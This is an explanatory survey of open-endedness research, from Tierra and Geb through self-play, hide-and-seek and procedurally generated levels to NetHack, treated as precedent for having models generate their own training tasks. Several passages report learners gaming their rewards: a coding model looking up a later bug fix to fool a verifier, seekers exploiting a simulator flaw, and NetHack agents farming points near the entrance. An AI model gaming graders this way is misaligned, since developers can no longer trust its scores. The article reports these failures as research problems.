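# Open-Endedness Research as a Precedent for Automatic Generation of Training Tasks

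## What open-ended growth means and how it would be recognised

Open-endedness research is a field of computer science that tries to build systems that never stop inventing new challenges and learning from them. It grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, where researchers hoped to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution. It later spread to machine learning, where the invented challenges serve as training material. The field now matters in practice because developers train large language models on big collections of hand-built tasks, which are expensive and become less useful over time. If a model could write good tasks for itself, its training might no longer depend on hand-built ones. Researchers built systems that make their own tasks well before language models existed, and their results bear directly on whether this idea can work.

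### Tasks, environments and verifiers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learner, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model, attempts a task and receives a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the learner slightly to make behaviour that scored well more likely.

A task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a way of scoring success. The environment is the simulated or software world in which the learner acts. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of an environment that is a working copy of a spreadsheet program. One task in it is to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a single such environment can support hundreds of tasks. In another of their examples, the environment contains a software project with failing tests, and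 the task is to fix the bug.

The verifier, which people in the industry often call a grader, is the procedure that decides whether the learner succeeded. It runs the tests for the software project and compares the spreadsheet with a reference solution. Learners can fool a verifier. For example, a coding model may look up the repair for a bug in a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to such cheating first among the qualities they want.

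In games and robotics, a level is one particular setting of an environment, such as a single maze or obstacle course, and a curriculum is the changing selection of tasks a learner trains on. Much open-endedness research concerns programs that choose or create the curriculum as the learner improves.

### Why human-built tasks are a limited supply

Each task takes labour. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software-engineering tasks reaching $20,000. Environments cost extra, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack. These sums are small compared with what the same companies spend on computing, so money is probably not the tightest limit. Interviewees pointed instead to quality control. They said that finding experts is manageable, but that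 it is hard to make sure contractors have checked their work and not simply handed it to a language model.

A task is also useful for only a short time. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) states that learning ends when the agent has mastered its fixed set of environments. The same thing now happens to language models, which outgrow both the benchmarks and the training sets that developers use to improve them (*Learning from Saturated Data*, 2026). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

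Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, found that a model gains little from further training on problems it has nearly mastered. They had a small language model that was already good at mathematics attempt each of 7,500 training problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 problems every time, and another 2,147 more than 120 times. Further training on those 2,147 problems raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, raised it to 44.0%.

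The same experiment shows that a model can learn more from old tasks than it does by simply repeating them. Kim and colleagues collected the model's rare wrong solutions to the nearly mastered problems and restarted it partway through each one, at a point from which it recovered about half the time. That raised the average to 44.5%, slightly higher than training on fresh problems had. The gains then levelled off, and collecting failures a second time produced some more. But the supply of useful problems is still limited, because the method needs at least one failure to start from and the model never got 2,455 of the problems wrong.

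### Learnability

The reason is that the common training algorithms compare attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and each scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. If four succeed, the average is 0.5. The successes score above the average and the failures below it, so the algorithm strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common and weakens the rest. If all eight succeed, every attempt equals the average of 1 and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all eight fail, because no attempt is better than any other. Tasks that the model always or never solves therefore use computation without providing a training signal.

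Researchers summarise this with a score called learnability, p(1−p), where p is the solve rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes the formula from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. It interprets p as the chance that the learner has a success to learn from, 1−p as the room it has left to improve, and the product as the improvement one might expect. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a measure of how inconsistent the learner is. The paper proposes learnability as a replacement for estimates of regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) still uses the same formula.

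A companion formula in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts in a group succeed or all fail, which leaves no training signal, as p^G + (1−p)^G. Assuming the observed solve rate is the true one, the two formulas give these values for groups of eight:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Solve rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Chance that 8 new attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
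| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.125 | about 0.11 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.875 | about 0.11 | 34% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the case for using the score with language models. It showed that, for several standard algorithms and under simplifying assumptions, the expected gain from one small training step cannot exceed a quantity proportional to learnability. Foster and colleagues then trained models on whichever questions currently scored highest. These models matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and finished a few percentage points higher. On one set of school mathematics problems, though, the method began to run short of suitable questions as training accuracy neared 95%, because a fixed set has fewer of them left as the model improves. Foster and colleagues had to double the pool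 they searched to continue training.

Learnability also has flaws. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just landed heads or tails. The model will be right half the time, so the question gets the top score of 0.25, even though there is nothing to learn. The score also doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having. And a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of it. A task that the learner solves 2% of the time will show zero successes in eight attempts about 85% of the time. This is one reason why buyers of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, ask for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which separates very hard tasks from possibly impossible ones.

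### Two accounts of open-endedness

If any fixed set of tasks is eventually exhausted, the alternative is a process that keeps producing new ones. The older description of such a process comes from evolution. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) suggests thinking of life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that has kept inventing for billions of years. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed and select candidate solutions, run for perhaps a couple of days before they settle on an answer or exhaust what they can find. The paper describes an open-ended process as one that keeps generating novelty and ever greater complexity. It treats open-endedness as a matter of degree and accepts that judging it is partly subjective. For example, bicycle gears look like a real innovation only if the world has hills and the observer wants to climb them.

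Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, wrote that subjectivity into a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, game strategies or the skills of an agent in training. An observer watches the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Call the expected error of that prediction E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

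- It is novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- It is learnable: for every T, and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who follows the papers of another laboratory. The work is novel if a more surprising paper always comes along eventually, and learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the later ones. A television showing pure static fails on novelty, since a viewer who has grasped the statistics of the noise has nothing further to discover. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because past channels give no clue to the next. ("Learnable" here concerns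 an observer's predictions over a whole history. It is a different quantity from the p(1−p) of a single task.)

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse might find every design new but could never grasp the principles, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and not be surprised. The system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. They expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that walk them, to stall once its agents can solve every terrain its design allows.

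Unlike the 2017 account, the newer definition does not tie open-endedness to evolution, and it lets researchers measure open-endedness by choosing an observer and testing how well it predicts. This approach has two drawbacks. The novelty condition refers to an unending future, so no finite run can confirm it, and researchers can report only that the surprises have not stopped yet. The definition also describes an observer's predictions, which are only loosely connected to what a learner can do. Hughes and colleagues concede this. They count superhuman Go programs as open-ended for human observers, yet opponents have beaten such programs with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

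### More tasks, new kinds of task, and growing ability

For the question of training supply, ability is what counts, and it is easy to mistake other kinds of endlessness for it.

It is easy to generate an unlimited number of tasks. A few lines of code can print addition problems forever. Jiang makes the same point with the real numbers, a set that never ends and that most people would find uninteresting. A large number of tasks can still be useful. *Golden Goose* (2026) presents a way to turn ordinary internet text into what its title calls "unlimited" tasks with checkable answers. Training on these tasks improved models that had stopped gaining from existing data, even on logic puzzles that the tasks did not directly cover. But all of the tasks came from one recipe, and we cannot tell from the number of tasks how long the gains will last.

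A continuing stream of new kinds of task is much harder to get. A task generator is limited by its task space, the set of all tasks it could ever produce. A program that draws mazes, for example, can produce endless mazes but no other kind of task. Even a generator that escaped this limit would not guarantee a better learner. The new tasks might be too difficult, have too little in common for practice on one to help with the next, or make the learner forget what it already knew.

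In training, open-ended growth means that a system keeps gaining ability from tasks it makes itself, with no sign of a plateau, where further computation brings little or no gain. Researchers have to measure this growth on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training, because scores on the training tasks can mislead badly. In Foster and colleagues' runs on school mathematics, training accuracy approached 95% while accuracy on unseen problems of the same type stayed below 60%.

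Choosing which tasks to hold out is difficult. Many studies use a small set of levels designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that such sets are arbitrary, and instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels and report how the agent does on the ones it handles worst. This tests reliability more strictly, but it cannot measure ability outside the generator's task space, because the levels all come from that space. Hand-designed levels can fall outside it, but there are few of them, and once a learner solves nearly all of them, its score levels off even if it is still learning.

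Jiang wrote in 2023 that no artificial system had yet sustained an open-ended process. We need to answer four questions to test this claim against a particular system and to see how far later systems have changed the conclusion.

1. What generated the tasks? A random sampler, an evolutionary search, an opponent and a language model have different task spaces, and the task space sets the outer limit on what a learner can practise.
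2. Did ability on held-out tasks keep rising? A growing archive of tasks, or a rising training score, does not answer this.
3. What stopped it? The task space may have run out, the learner may have been too small, the verifier may have been open to cheating, or the experimenters may simply have reached the end of their computing budget with the curve still climbing.
4. What did people supply? Self-play in Go needs no human games, but people invented Go, and its rules settle who has won. In other systems people write the simulator, the verifier or the first few examples, and each of these is human labour that the word "automatic" can hide.

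## Artificial life and self-play, 1990 to 2021

The first systems built in the hope of open-ended growth had no list of tasks. In artificial life, small programs competed to survive, and what survival required depended on the other programs present. In self-play, a learner practises a game against copies of itself. The two lines of work developed largely separately, but in both, the challenge comes from other participants that are also changing, so researchers don't have to write each new task.

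### Tierra

At the start of the 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra as a world in which evolution would have no set goal. Most evolutionary software relied on a fitness function, a formula the programmer uses to score candidates and decide which ones reproduce. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray argued that such selection can never be as creative as natural selection. Tierra's organisms are short computer programs, and the first could only copy itself.

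Ray began each run by placing one 80-instruction program, the ancestor, in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, works out its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running. The system gives each program a short turn on the processor. Once about 375 programs have filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, beginning with the oldest and the most error-prone. The system also flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flips others at a slower background rate. Programs that copy themselves faster or last longer leave more descendants.

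Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Ray traced one to a single flipped bit, which changed the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce on their own, but Tierra lets programs run, but not overwrite, each other's code, so they used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby.

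Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could overcome this resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code reset the parasite's processor so that it copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out, and the survivors, now closely related, evolved into programs that could reproduce only beside one another. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded these groups by settling between neighbours. The arms race took about a billion instructions, and Ray had designed none of the strategies.

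Longer runs were less eventful. Populations of programs around 80 instructions long lasted for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. These populations alternated between stable periods and sudden change, but Ray did not see them evolve to substantially larger sizes in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. A run of 15 billion instructions did produce an ingenious loop that did three rounds of copying per pass, which improved the one skill the ancestor already had.

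Maley argues in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that after the first parasites, most innovations in Tierra drove existing species extinct rather than opening up resources that no program had used before, so species turned over without diversity growing. Programs in Tierra could compete only for memory and processor time, and they had a limited number of ways to copy themselves or exploit a neighbour's copying.

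Avida, a related system that Adami and Brown introduced in 1994, lets programs earn extra processor time by carrying out calculations. In a 2003 experiment, Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, and the hardest evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest, it evolved in none of 50. The easier operations were evidently necessary as stepping stones, but they came from a fixed list that people had chosen.

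### A test for unbounded evolution

Researchers needed a way to tell continuing innovation from mere turnover. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed measures for this, called evolutionary activity statistics, based on the premise that useful innovations persist. Bedau, Snyder and Packard used them in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998) to sort evolving systems into classes.

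The method starts with a choice of component, such as a gene or a species. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ(t), which rises by one for every time step in which the component exists and drops out of the count when it goes extinct. Three quantities follow:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of all the counters. Dividing it by D(t) gives mean activity.
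- New activity is the share contributed by components that have only just lasted long enough for their survival to look like more than luck.

To find out how long a component can persist by chance alone, the experimenters run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real system. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but randomly picks which individuals reproduce and which die, so fitness has no effect on what survives in it.

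A system shows unbounded evolution if new activity keeps appearing and total activity grows without limit. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in fossil data on 7,111 biological families. They did not find it in Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. Under its best settings, Echo kept producing useful innovations, but its diversity stayed within a fixed range. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time would do better.

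In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Alastair Channon reported statistics showing unbounded evolution in 17 of 20 runs of Geb, a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most 400 agents. Each agent's genes grow a small neural network that controls when the agent turns, moves, and mates with or kills the agent in front of it. Geb has no fitness function. In two of the other three runs the population effectively died out, and in the third it got stuck with a single species that had stopped reproducing.

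Channon then criticised the test because a shadow that starts out like the real population drifts away from it over millions of steps and becomes a poor comparison. A single old gene can also inflate the mean. If a system holds three genes with counters at 1,000, 20 and 10, the mean is about 343 but the median is 20. As long as the oldest gene never disappears, the mean will keep rising, even if the typical gene lasts no longer than before. Channon's 2006 paper, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps and required the median to grow as well. Geb passed again, in 15 of 20 runs.

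### Whether passing the test means growth worth having

Maley had already tried to show that the test was too easy. In one of his toy models, parasites with 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid of unchanging hosts and did better when more of their bits matched the host's. Maley judged that even this model showed unbounded activity, and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve something the statistics don't measure. Channon disputed the result because the model produced less new activity than its own shadow and Maley had observed only its early growth. Stout and Spector later tried to fool the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed, which suggests that the revised test is hard to pass by a trick.

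The statistics behind Geb's success show that genes persist for more than accidental reasons, but not what the agents have learned to do. Early in a run, an observer can see what has evolved. The first dominant species spins in tight circles while killing and mating, and "rebels" then appear that turn to face the spinners and attack. After that, Channon found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours. Geb also had no held-out tasks that might have shown what the agents had learned.

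Complexity in Geb also grows extremely slowly. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that help build its neural network. Enlarging only the world or only the permitted network soon stopped increasing complexity. Enlarging both kept increasing it, but each doubling of the world's side length and the neuron limit added fewer than two genes. Channon's later paper, *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, extrapolates that trend to a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents and estimates about 53 active genes, compared with roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm.

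The same paper states that Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the stricter test. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) studied a newer candidate, a world in which agents eat one another and clone themselves. Total activity appeared to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, but new activity was zero for most of every run, so none passed in full. They caution that they judged the curves by eye, and that counting species instead of genes might change the result.

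### Minimal criterion coevolution

In Tierra and Geb, the challenges are implicit in the behaviour of other organisms. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) makes them explicit by evolving mazes and maze-solvers side by side. It replaces competition for the highest score with a minimal criterion, the least an organism must accomplish before it may reproduce (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*).

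Under this criterion, a maze survives if at least one solver gets through it, and a solver survives if it gets through at least one maze. The solvers are small neural networks that steer a simulated robot. The experimenters first find solvers for a few simple mazes. Mazes and solvers then produce slightly altered offspring, which join the population if they meet the criterion, and the oldest members are removed when space runs out. A single run produced a wide variety of mazes together with solvers for them. The method addresses a basic problem of task generation because it adds a new maze only if an existing solver can complete it.

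But nothing in the method favours harder mazes. A maze with two walls that nearly every solver can manage and a maze with twenty walls that only one can manage both meet the criterion, so they are equally eligible to reproduce. Complexity rises only because the run starts close to the simplest possible maze. Random changes can remove only a few walls but can add many, so as the population spreads out, its most complex mazes gradually become more complex. Some biologists suggest that much of the increase in the complexity of living things came about through the same kind of passive drift.

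Drift has serious drawbacks as a source of training tasks. The easy mazes never go away, and a solver has to solve only one maze to survive, so it is under no pressure to become good at mazes in general. The fixed outer size of Brant and Stanley's mazes also limited how intricate they could become. POET, the later system that evolves obstacle courses, keeps a minimal criterion but also trains its walkers to improve.

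### Self-play and AlphaZero

Self-play supplies the pressure that drift lacks. In a two-player game, the opponent is a large part of the task. A beginner and a grandmaster get no useful training signal from playing only each other, because the grandmaster wins every game. A learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half of the games that are not drawn, which keeps learnability near its maximum. If a round of training raises its win rate against its old self to 60%, the improved version becomes the next opponent and the rate returns to 50%. The task gets harder as the learner improves, without anyone having to adjust it.

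DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, is the best-known demonstration of self-play. It was given the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games. It played against itself, searching ahead to choose its moves, and trained a neural network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish had played no part in the training, so the result was evidence of ability at chess and not just of progress against itself.

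Its gains in chess had become small by the end of training. One likely reason is that strong players draw more often, which leaves fewer decisive games to learn from. Evenly matched games between two copies also don't guarantee all-round strength, because both copies can share a weakness that neither exploits. For example, amateur-level strategies can defeat superhuman Go programs.

A more basic objection is that self-play changes the opponent but not the game. It gave AlphaZero new positions and plans to deal with, but always within rules that people had written. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and a network trained on chess could not play Go.

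### Autocurricula and hide-and-seek

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues gave the most developed reply in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They imagine a solitary version of Go, where one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. People have studied the two-player game on the same board for many centuries. The rules can stay fixed while the problems change, because each player's solution becomes the other's next problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum. They present it as a hypothesis and say only that the challenges may grow more complex "under certain conditions".

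OpenAI tested the idea in a richer environment than a board game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock objects in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scoring was the reverse. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

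| Team | New behaviour | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Running away and chasing | Early in training |
| Hiders | Building shelters out of boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Climbing in over a ramp | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Locking the ramps out of reach | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking every box before building | Later still |

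Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. The seekers could ride boxes only because of an unintended property of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. The hiders' final defence left the seekers no reply, because a seeker cannot move an object that the hiders have locked. Baker and colleagues report no further phases after this sixth one. The autocurriculum produced tasks that its designers had not foreseen, but it appears to have exhausted what the agents could do with boxes and ramps.

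The researchers also tested whether the skills were useful elsewhere by retraining the agents on five separate tests of memory, counting and building. On three of the five, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher than agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. Hundreds of millions of episodes of hide-and-seek had therefore helped the agents with some other tasks, but had not given them a broad advantage.

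### Alice and Bob

In hide-and-seek, tasks arise as a side effect of competition. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2017) instead gives one agent the explicit job of setting them. This agent, Alice, acts for a while and then stops. A second agent, Bob, is placed in the same environment and must either undo what Alice did or start where she started and reach the state in which she stopped. Alice sets the task by doing it, so repeating it is always possible, and the verifier only has to compare two states. Language-model systems with a proposer and a solver divide the work in a similar way.

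If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are:

- Bob: −γt_B
- Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here γ is a constant that scales the rewards. Bob earns more by finishing quickly. Alice earns more when Bob is slow, but loses by spending many steps herself. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time left in the episode. With γ = 1 and a limit of 80 steps for the two of them together, the rule gives these results:

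| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finishes in 5 steps | 0 | −5 |
| 10 | Finishes in 25 steps | 15 | −25 |
| 10 | Fails, with 70 steps left | 60 | −70 |
| 60 | Fails, with 20 steps left | 0 | −20 |

Alice earns the most reward for tasks that she can do quickly and Bob cannot do. This favours tasks just beyond Bob's ability, since they tend to take her the fewest steps of any he cannot do. Once Bob masters a task, it stops earning her reward and she has to find another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues mixed this game with ordinary training on a target task. Bob then needed fewer attempts at the target task, and in some cases he reached a higher final score.

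The reward rule differs from learnability in that Alice's reward is highest when Bob fails outright, where learnability falls to zero. If Alice finds something that Bob cannot learn, she can keep collecting reward for it indefinitely. For example, if Bob's job is to undo her actions, she can take any irreversible action, so that version suits only environments where most actions can be reversed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also point out that Alice has an incentive to find the single hardest thing for Bob, but none to explore the variety of things he finds hard.

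By their own analysis, the curriculum eventually ends in a small environment with a finite number of states, under ideal conditions. Bob learns the fastest route between any two states that Alice might choose, after which Alice can receive no further reward.

OpenAI applied the scheme to a simulated robot arm in 2021, in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice moved objects on a table and Bob had to reproduce the arrangement. When Bob failed, it trained on a recording of Alice's movements, so it could learn even from tasks it had never solved. Bob could then handle held-out tasks that Alice had not been told to set, including laying a table and stacking blocks. These tasks were all still arrangements of objects on a table, the only kind of task Alice could express.

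## Procedurally generated game levels, 2018 to 2020

In self-play, the opponent supplies new problems, but an agent alone in a maze or a platform game has no opponent. Researchers therefore borrowed a technique from the games industry called procedural content generation, in which a program builds the levels instead of a designer. They used it mainly to prevent memorisation, because agents trained on a few fixed levels often learned little beyond those levels.

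### How a level generator works

A level generator is an ordinary program, written by people, that takes random numbers as input. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote one for each of four arcade games. In their version of Zelda, the player must pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The generator builds a level in five steps:

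1. Draw a random maze.
2. Remove some of its walls at random.
3. Put the player on a random empty square.
4. Put the key and the door at random places far from the player.
5. Scatter enemies, also far from the player.

Justesen and colleagues estimate that these few steps can produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels for each game, depending on the difficulty setting. The designers built their knowledge of what makes a level playable into the steps, and every level has the same key, door and rules.

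Many generators start from a single number, called a seed, that fixes all the random choices. Researchers can then recreate any level exactly and, with little extra work, get held-out tasks by reserving some seeds for testing.

### Agents that memorise levels

Justesen and colleagues first trained agents on one hand-designed Zelda level. The agents scored about 7 out of 8 points on it, but did worse than random play on three of the other four hand-designed levels. Agents trained on four levels together scored high on those four but 1.9 on the fifth.

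OpenAI found the same weakness with a longer series of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. In one experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order, moving on after each success and returning to the first level after a failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but a test on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

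### How many levels are enough

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), measured how much variety a learner needs. It introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward.

Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth played a new level every time, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The experiment used two neural networks, a simple one and a deeper one, and was repeated five times. The table gives the share of levels solved, first on the training levels and then on new ones.

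| Training levels | Simple network: training / new | Deeper network: training / new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% / 67% | 99% / 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% / 73% | 98% / 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% / 78% | 98% / 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% / 88% | 98% / 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% / 90% | 98% / 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training levels and new levels had almost closed. Adding more levels barely helped either network, and the simple one still solved only about 90% of levels even with an unlimited supply. The limit was the network itself, since the deeper one did better with the same levels and the same amount of training.

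In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for each game. Agents memorised the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones took as many as 10,000 levels. Few developers would pay people to build that many, since 10,000 would cost $2 million at $200 each, the lowest price that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a language-model task.

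More variety sometimes improved scores on the training levels too. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins to collect, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on the easy levels in a large random set and uses them on the hard ones.

### Levels that follow the agent

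A random set of levels may not include any that are easy enough for an untrained agent to learn from. In the road-crossing game Frogs, the player scores a point for reaching the far side and nothing otherwise. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on new Frogs levels at full difficulty for 40 million steps, and the agents never learned to win.

They then adjusted the difficulty to the agent's performance. It started at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. Under this rule the difficulty settles where the agent wins about half the time, which is the point of greatest learnability. Agents trained this way won 57% of new Frogs levels at full difficulty. The results in the other three games were less encouraging. The table shows average scores on new levels at full difficulty.

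| Game | Random play | Trained at full difficulty | Trained with adaptive difficulty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Zelda | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Solarfox | −4.6 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 51.8 |
| Boulderdash | 3.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 29.8 |

In Boulderdash, the player wins by collecting at least ten gems and then leaving through a door. The agents learned to score points but stopped winning once the difficulty reached about 0.2, so the difficulty never rose further and they got no practice on hard levels. Agents that trained at full difficulty from the start did better, probably because each gem earned points, which let them learn from levels they did not win. Wins and losses were too crude a measure of what the agents could learn from, and researchers working on unsupervised environment design later looked for better ways to choose among generated levels.

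### Endless levels, few skills

The number of possible levels is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because even a small grid has an enormous number of layouts. If each cell in a 10-by-10 grid is either open or walled, every cell doubles the number of possible layouts, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that printed a billion layouts a second would need about 40 trillion years to print them all.

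But one short search routine can handle every layout. It starts at the entrance and marks each open cell next to it, then each unmarked open cell next to those, and so on. If the marks reach the exit, following them back gives a shortest route. If they stop spreading first, no route exists. The routine marks each cell at most once, so it never needs more than 100 marks. A learner that has mastered it can learn nothing more from the other layouts, however many there are.

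In Cobbe and colleagues' maze experiments, part of the CoinRun project, an agent approached this limit. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, and the agent could see only the area around it, so it also had to explore and remember. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 68% of new ones. With 128,000 mazes it solved 99.1%, and doubling the number to 256,000 raised that to only 99.2%. The generator could have kept producing new mazes almost indefinitely, but the agent had already learned nearly everything it could from a tiny fraction of them.

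Kate Compton, who designs generative software, uses oatmeal to describe the same problem. A program can easily produce 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, each with its oats in different positions, but people will see only a lot of oatmeal. In training, a difference between two levels matters only if it calls for different behaviour. Once an agent solves nearly every maze it meets, learnability is close to zero for all of them, even though no two are alike.

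### NetHack, where the learner stalled first

Some generated games contain far more to learn. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987 and drawn with text characters, has more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, which interact in complicated ways. For example, Medusa's gaze kills any player who sees her, so a player might cover their eyes with a towel while fighting her, or use a mirror to turn her to stone. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 generated levels, retrieve an amulet, return to the surface and pass through five final levels. Players call winning "ascending". Even experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to do it, and a player who dies must start a new game.

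Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, connected NetHack to reinforcement learning software and trained agents for a billion steps, with a new dungeon for every game. Playing as a monk, the agents reached dungeon level 5.4 on average and level 11 at best. They died near the start of the game and never reached its later levels. Memorisation was not the main obstacle, because the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar dungeons narrowed once training included at least 1,000 dungeon seeds.

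*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that hand-written programs in the competition beat agents trained by deep reinforcement learning by a large margin, and that no entrant came close to winning the game. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, attributes the difficulty of learning NetHack from scratch to rare rewards, extremely long games, randomness, and the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result.

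Researchers had also made the problem harder through their choice of score and interface. Most trained agents to maximise NetHack's in-game score. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts, explains that monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the entrance and collect points indefinitely. Many agents also could not see the contents of the menus they opened. The article proposes rewarding agents for each new part of the map they see, so that they eventually have to go deeper to earn more reward.

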